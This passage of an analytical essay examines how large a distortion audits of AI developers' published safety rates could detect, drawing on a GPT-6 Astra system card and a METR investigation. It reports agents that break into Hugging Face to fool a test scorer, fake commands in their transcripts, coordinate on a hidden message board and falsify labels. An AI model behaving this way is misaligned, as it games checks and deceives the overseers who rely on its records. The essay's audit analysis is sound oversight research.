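Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For an AI audit, a regulator could arrange for a developer to submit 2,000 test records with 20 false entries. An auditor who honestly did a record check with 80% power would have a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of reporting nothing in three such tests. Reporting nothing in all three would therefore be strong evidence that the auditor either didn't look or didn't report, and the method wouldn't require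 many developers. As with canaries, the auditor must not be able to tell the planted cases from real ones, which is difficult in a field where everyone knows everyone else.

The audit firms that worked under both of Gujarat's arrangements became more truthful without any change of personnel, so regulators in a field with few auditors may not need to find new ones. Having few AI developers may be a bigger problem than having few auditors. In Bova's model, cutting the number of auditors to ten made no difference, but cutting the number of AI companies to ten weakened the benefits of paying auditors well.

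A developer may also not correct its practice after an auditor reports a distortion. A true attack success rate of 3.0% is 1.5 times a limit of 2.0%. When plants in Gujarat exceeded pollution limits by a similar proportion, the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties, and the plants hardly reduced their pollution even when auditors reported it more honestly.

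## What size of distortion could today's audits of AI developers detect?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, gives several misbehaviour rates with the number of runs behind them. If someone had left out a third of the bad cases, an auditor who repeated the test with the same number of runs would reliably notice in only two of the five rates examined here. Outside evaluators rarely get to repeat a developer's own tests, and they often have only a few days with a new model. The investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had enough records to find false entries, but OpenAI had selected those records and the investigators couldn't run the main model involved.

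### Results with a published count

The first of the five rates in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from simulated office work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last step of each. An AI monitor graded each result for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at that level or above, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73.

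Two more rates come from Apollo Research, which gave both models a simulated research task and counted how often they falsified data labels. The last two come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and counted attacks on outside software projects. AISI then repeated the test with instructions that more explicitly ruled out using the internet.

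The table treats all runs as independent and asks what an equally large re-run could detect if the reported rate were too low.

| Result | Reported | Minimum detectable distortion | Chance of noticing a missing third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, severity 3 or above in coding tasks | 34 of 54,218 (0.063%) | 0.044 points | 58% |
| Astra, falsified labels | 17 of 10,000 (0.17%) | 0.18 points | 37% |
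| GPT-5.6 Sol, falsified labels | 36 of 100 (36%) | 17 points | 83% |
| Astra, attacks with unclear limits | 60 of 499 (12.0%) | 5.6 points | 85% |
| Astra, attacks with explicit limits | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | 1.9 points | under 1% |

The last row uses exact counts because the numbers are small. An auditor would need to see at least nine attacks in 500 runs to flag a report of two. The audit would reach 80% power only if the true rate were about 2.3%, nearly six times the reported rate.

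For rare events, the chance of noticing a missing third depends on the number of bad cases and hardly at all on the number of runs. If a developer reports k cases when there were 1.5k, the gap is 0.5k and chance typically moves it by √(2.5k). Setting the gap equal to 2.487 times that noise gives

k = 2.487² × 2.5 / 0.25 ≈ 62

If a report lists fewer than about 62 bad cases, a re-run of the same size therefore can't reliably detect that a third of the actual cases were left out. OpenAI reported only 34 flags from more than 54,000 tasks, and it would need about 99,000 tasks to reach 62. The comparison between the two models is much easier to check. If Astra had really received 73 flags, the same number as GPT-5.6 Sol, a re-run would catch the difference about 98% of the time.

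An outsider can't repeat the coding simulation without OpenAI's internal conversations, so checking the stored results is more practical. If 17 severe cases were hidden among the tasks without a severe flag, an auditor would have to rescore about 4,900 of those tasks for an 80% chance of finding one. Someone hiding a severe case would more plausibly downgrade it to severity 1 or 2. If all 17 were among the roughly 7,400 tasks with those lower flags, rescoring about 670 of those tasks would give the same chance. Both sample sizes assume that the auditor's grader agrees with OpenAI's whenever nobody has changed the grade.

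Astra's ability to recognise tests matters more for some of these rates than for others. In the coding simulation, it mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. Even if Astra never earned a severe flag when it mentioned a test, its rate in real use would be about 0.069% instead of 0.063%, a difference far too small for a re-run to detect. Apollo found such remarks in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. If the same share applied to the label task and Astra never falsified labels when it made such remarks, its rate the rest of the time would be about 0.34%, double the reported one. Both calculations miss cases where Astra recognised a test without mentioning it. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates it found are not substantial evidence about the model's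 alignment in either direction.

AISI and Apollo counted the results themselves, so OpenAI couldn't have changed them without the evaluators noticing. Their runs also suggest how large a test outsiders can manage. If an auditor made 500 attempts to check the running example's 2.0%, which came from 2,000 attempts, the minimum detectable distortion would be about 2.4 points, which means a true rate more than double the reported one.

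### Results without a count

OpenAI reports that in simulated workplaces, Astra caused an unintended harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 3.4% of cases, or 3.0% when it had a policy telling it when to ask for approval. The table of results doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 2,000, a re-run of the same size could detect a distortion of 1.6 percentage points. Distinguishing 3.4% from 3.0% with the usual error rates would take about 24,000 runs with the policy and as many without it, so readers can't know whether the policy helped Astra. Its effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, is much easier to establish.

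Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 prompt-injection attacks to estimate an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. This result is also ambiguous because several attacks can target the same scenario, so the effective sample may be much smaller than 1,810.

AISI's later report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), shows how far models got in attacking software that other programs depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) says Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, again without giving the number of runs. If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 completed attacks for Astra and 3 for GPT-5.6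 Sol, but much larger numbers also fit.

The next table shows the minimum detectable distortion, in percentage points, for three assumed sizes. In the second row, a run is one scenario with 15 attempts.

| Reported rate | 50 runs | 500 runs | 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4%, harmful workplace outcomes | 15 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 8.5%, prompt injection | 18 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 6.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol's completed attacks | 17 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
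| 29.2%, Astra's completed attacks | 24 | 7.4 | 3.6 |

Even with only 48 runs per model, the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% would be unlikely to arise by chance. But 48 runs are too few to check whether the 29.2% should have been 40%.

Astra's 29.2% is also 17 points above the 60 in 499 (12%) that OpenAI's card reports from AISI's work on the same behaviour. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain that gap, but a different set of tasks, a longer time limit or a stricter definition of an attack could. AISI's researchers sorted the stages of each attack by hand after the runs, and note that some runs hit the budget limit before the model could go further. An auditor who compared the two figures without knowing the methods might suspect a large distortion where there was none.

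A published margin of error can stand in for a missing count. OpenAI prints 95% intervals beside its results for a fixed set of jailbreaks. For a rate p with a margin of h on either side, the implied number of independent trials is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

A refusal rate of 98% with a margin of error of one percentage point, for example, implies about 750 trials. If the developer's interval already allows for related prompts, this figure is the effective sample size an auditor needs.

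Developers also revise their own published figures. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The error was a distortion in the sense used here, though nothing suggests that it was deliberate. OpenAI also warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. It adds that most scores in earlier cards can't be compared directly because graders and test sets have changed.

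### Days, runs and dollars

Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which they work. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five business days with Astra and got four. SecureBio had already narrowed its assessment to fit. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release.

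An auditor with only a few days of access can still collect a large sample. Apollo had Astra for three days, two of them with fast access, and its results include 30,000 runs of the label task, of which 10,000 were ordinary and 20,000 had a prompt explaining the harm that false labels would do. That is ten times the 3,000 attempts an auditor needs for the running example. A test that software can run and grade fits into a few days once it is ready. Building a realistic test, matching the developer's harness and reading the results take longer, and four days leave very little time for any of them.

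Long hacking tests are the exception, because they are run too few times for an audit to detect small distortions. In Zero Energy, AISI's hardest such test, a model must take over the network of a fictional research company. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Twelve successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. If a developer reported success in 6 of 12 runs, an auditor that also did 12 runs could reliably detect an understatement only if it was at least 40 percentage points.

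Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of $168 and 15.4 hours for a GPT-6.2 Astra run. Detecting that a 55% success rate had been reported as 50% takes 1,230 runs each by the developer and the auditor. At those medians, the auditor's runs would cost about $207,000. To finish within the six calendar days that SecureBio had, the auditor would need to keep more than 130 copies of the simulated network running at once. It would also need an exact copy of the developer's set-up. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. An auditor who had fixed that mistake might have measured a lower success rate.

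AISI has released optstop, a tool that could reduce such costs. According to AISI, the tool keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. An auditor using it to test a reported figure would still need a stopping rule that limits false alarms.

### The Hugging Face investigation as an audit

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been using a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

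Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their agreement covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. These terms would also have determined how well the investigators could check a published safety figure, though they weren't checking one here.

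The investigators couldn't have done a re-run, because about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

A record check could have detected much smaller distortions, given a suitable sample. The team received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, far more than the 161 records needed to find a one-point distortion when rescoring is perfect. But OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the attack or of the message board. Such a selection suits an investigation of the attack. It can't establish how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test. To check a rate, the auditor would need a random sample from all the runs.

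METR could partly test whether the transcripts were complete. The message board had a separate record of more than 70,000 messages and files, so the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. But a sample of 100 can easily miss a small gap. If transcripts were missing for 1% of messages, the sample would include none of those messages 37% of the time. The check was also limited because OpenAI had supplied both the transcripts and the message board's record.

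Many transcripts were also missing small parts, and METR estimated that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A gap of that size could hide a one-point distortion. For example, if a developer hands over 1,800 of 2,000 test records and 36 of them show successful attacks, the success rate in those records is 2.0%. If 24 of the 200 missing records also show successful attacks, the rate across all 2,000 is 3.0%.

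The agents had altered some of the records. They had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but its automatic search missed some that it knew about. An auditor who rescored those transcripts would be grading commands that were never run. OpenAI collected the message-board data on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored it. METR considers it unlikely that they changed the data but couldn't rule it out. A digest published at the end of each day would have shown whether anything recorded before the agents gained those rights had been changed.

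Another problem was that many transcripts were millions of word fragments long, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. One of these AI analysts missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR says it couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the model. OpenAI provided free computing credits for the analysis, which used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, checking 150 similar transcripts would cost about $46,000, though a grader with one narrow question should cost much less.

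OpenAI gave METR more access as the work went on. It had planned a single two-day visit and about 285 transcripts. When METR pointed out the gaps in its data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but it had to rely on the company's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts. That falls short of the higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

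OpenAI limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some quantitative details. METR states at the start of the report that the redactions concealed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. In an audit of a safety figure, the number of records and the size of the gap would be non-public information, so a developer with the same rights could remove the central finding. Readers would then have to rely on the auditor to tell them that something important was missing.

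### Reasons for limiting access

According to Goyal and colleagues, developers worry mainly about trade secrets and the privacy of personal data. Researchers have used even ordinary query access to work out a model's characteristics, extract training data and train a cheaper imitation. Stored test records raise these concerns more strongly because they can contain customers' conversations or instructions for a working attack.

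Developers can also reasonably want proof that an outside laboratory can contain a model before they hand over a version without safeguards. Later in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own hacking tests, because a misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. AISI has reported a similar failure in one of its own tests, in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This security concern is weaker for a record check, because the auditor reads old results without running a model.

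METR argues that investigating the most serious incidents requires wider access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review these investigations, run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers worked against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

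Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors bargain over several resources at once, for instance by accepting more queries or computing power in place of access to a model's internal calculations. Their experiments showed that this is a poor trade if the developer may have altered the answers. For an attack success rate, a random sample of stored responses would be the more useful concession. The auditor could read the sample on the company's premises without seeing the model's weights or taking any data away.

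### Laws, pledges and independence

In September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document on AI safety. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary and covers only practices, so a company could meet it by having an auditor review its procedures without recalculating any published rates. NPR also reports that the EU's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators.

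Goyal and colleagues describe a move towards mandatory audits and related assessments, citing recent laws in New York City, California and the EU, and a US federal bill that would require audits of frontier AI companies. They also show how narrow a legal duty can be. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in didn't meet that definition, and an attack success rate reported as 2.0% instead of 3.0% would be even further from meeting it.

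Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with developers or what their reports must include. Each auditor therefore has to negotiate the sample size, the tolerance and access to raw records. AEF-1 helps by requiring evaluators to disclose their conditions and conflicts of interest, but its 20 business days specify a length of time rather than a sample size. To catch the one-point distortion in the running example, a rule would have to require about 3,000 attempts from each side, or a complete and fixed set of records that the auditor can sample itself.

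Embedded evaluators could get such records more easily, see discarded runs, and sample records without warning. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has expressed interest in a similar arrangement. But Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, which gives it a reason to avoid a public dispute over a discrepancy of a percentage point.

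Nonprofit evaluators have similar but weaker ties. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it has disclosed that its need for unreleased models and free computing power encourages it to stay on good terms with them. During the Hugging Face investigation, its staff also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. METR says this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates, including rules on how extensive evaluations must be, would change this.

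A mandate could still leave developers free to choose a lenient auditor. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, criticises proposals for government-licensed verifiers that compete for developers' business. He compares these verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate packages of loans and could replace them if a rating was too low. Penalties may also be too small to matter. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. Random assignment, part of the Gujarat scheme, would remove the developer's choice, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. That loss may be acceptable for checking a published rate, because the statistical methods are already known and the auditor mainly needs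 a reason to report what it finds.
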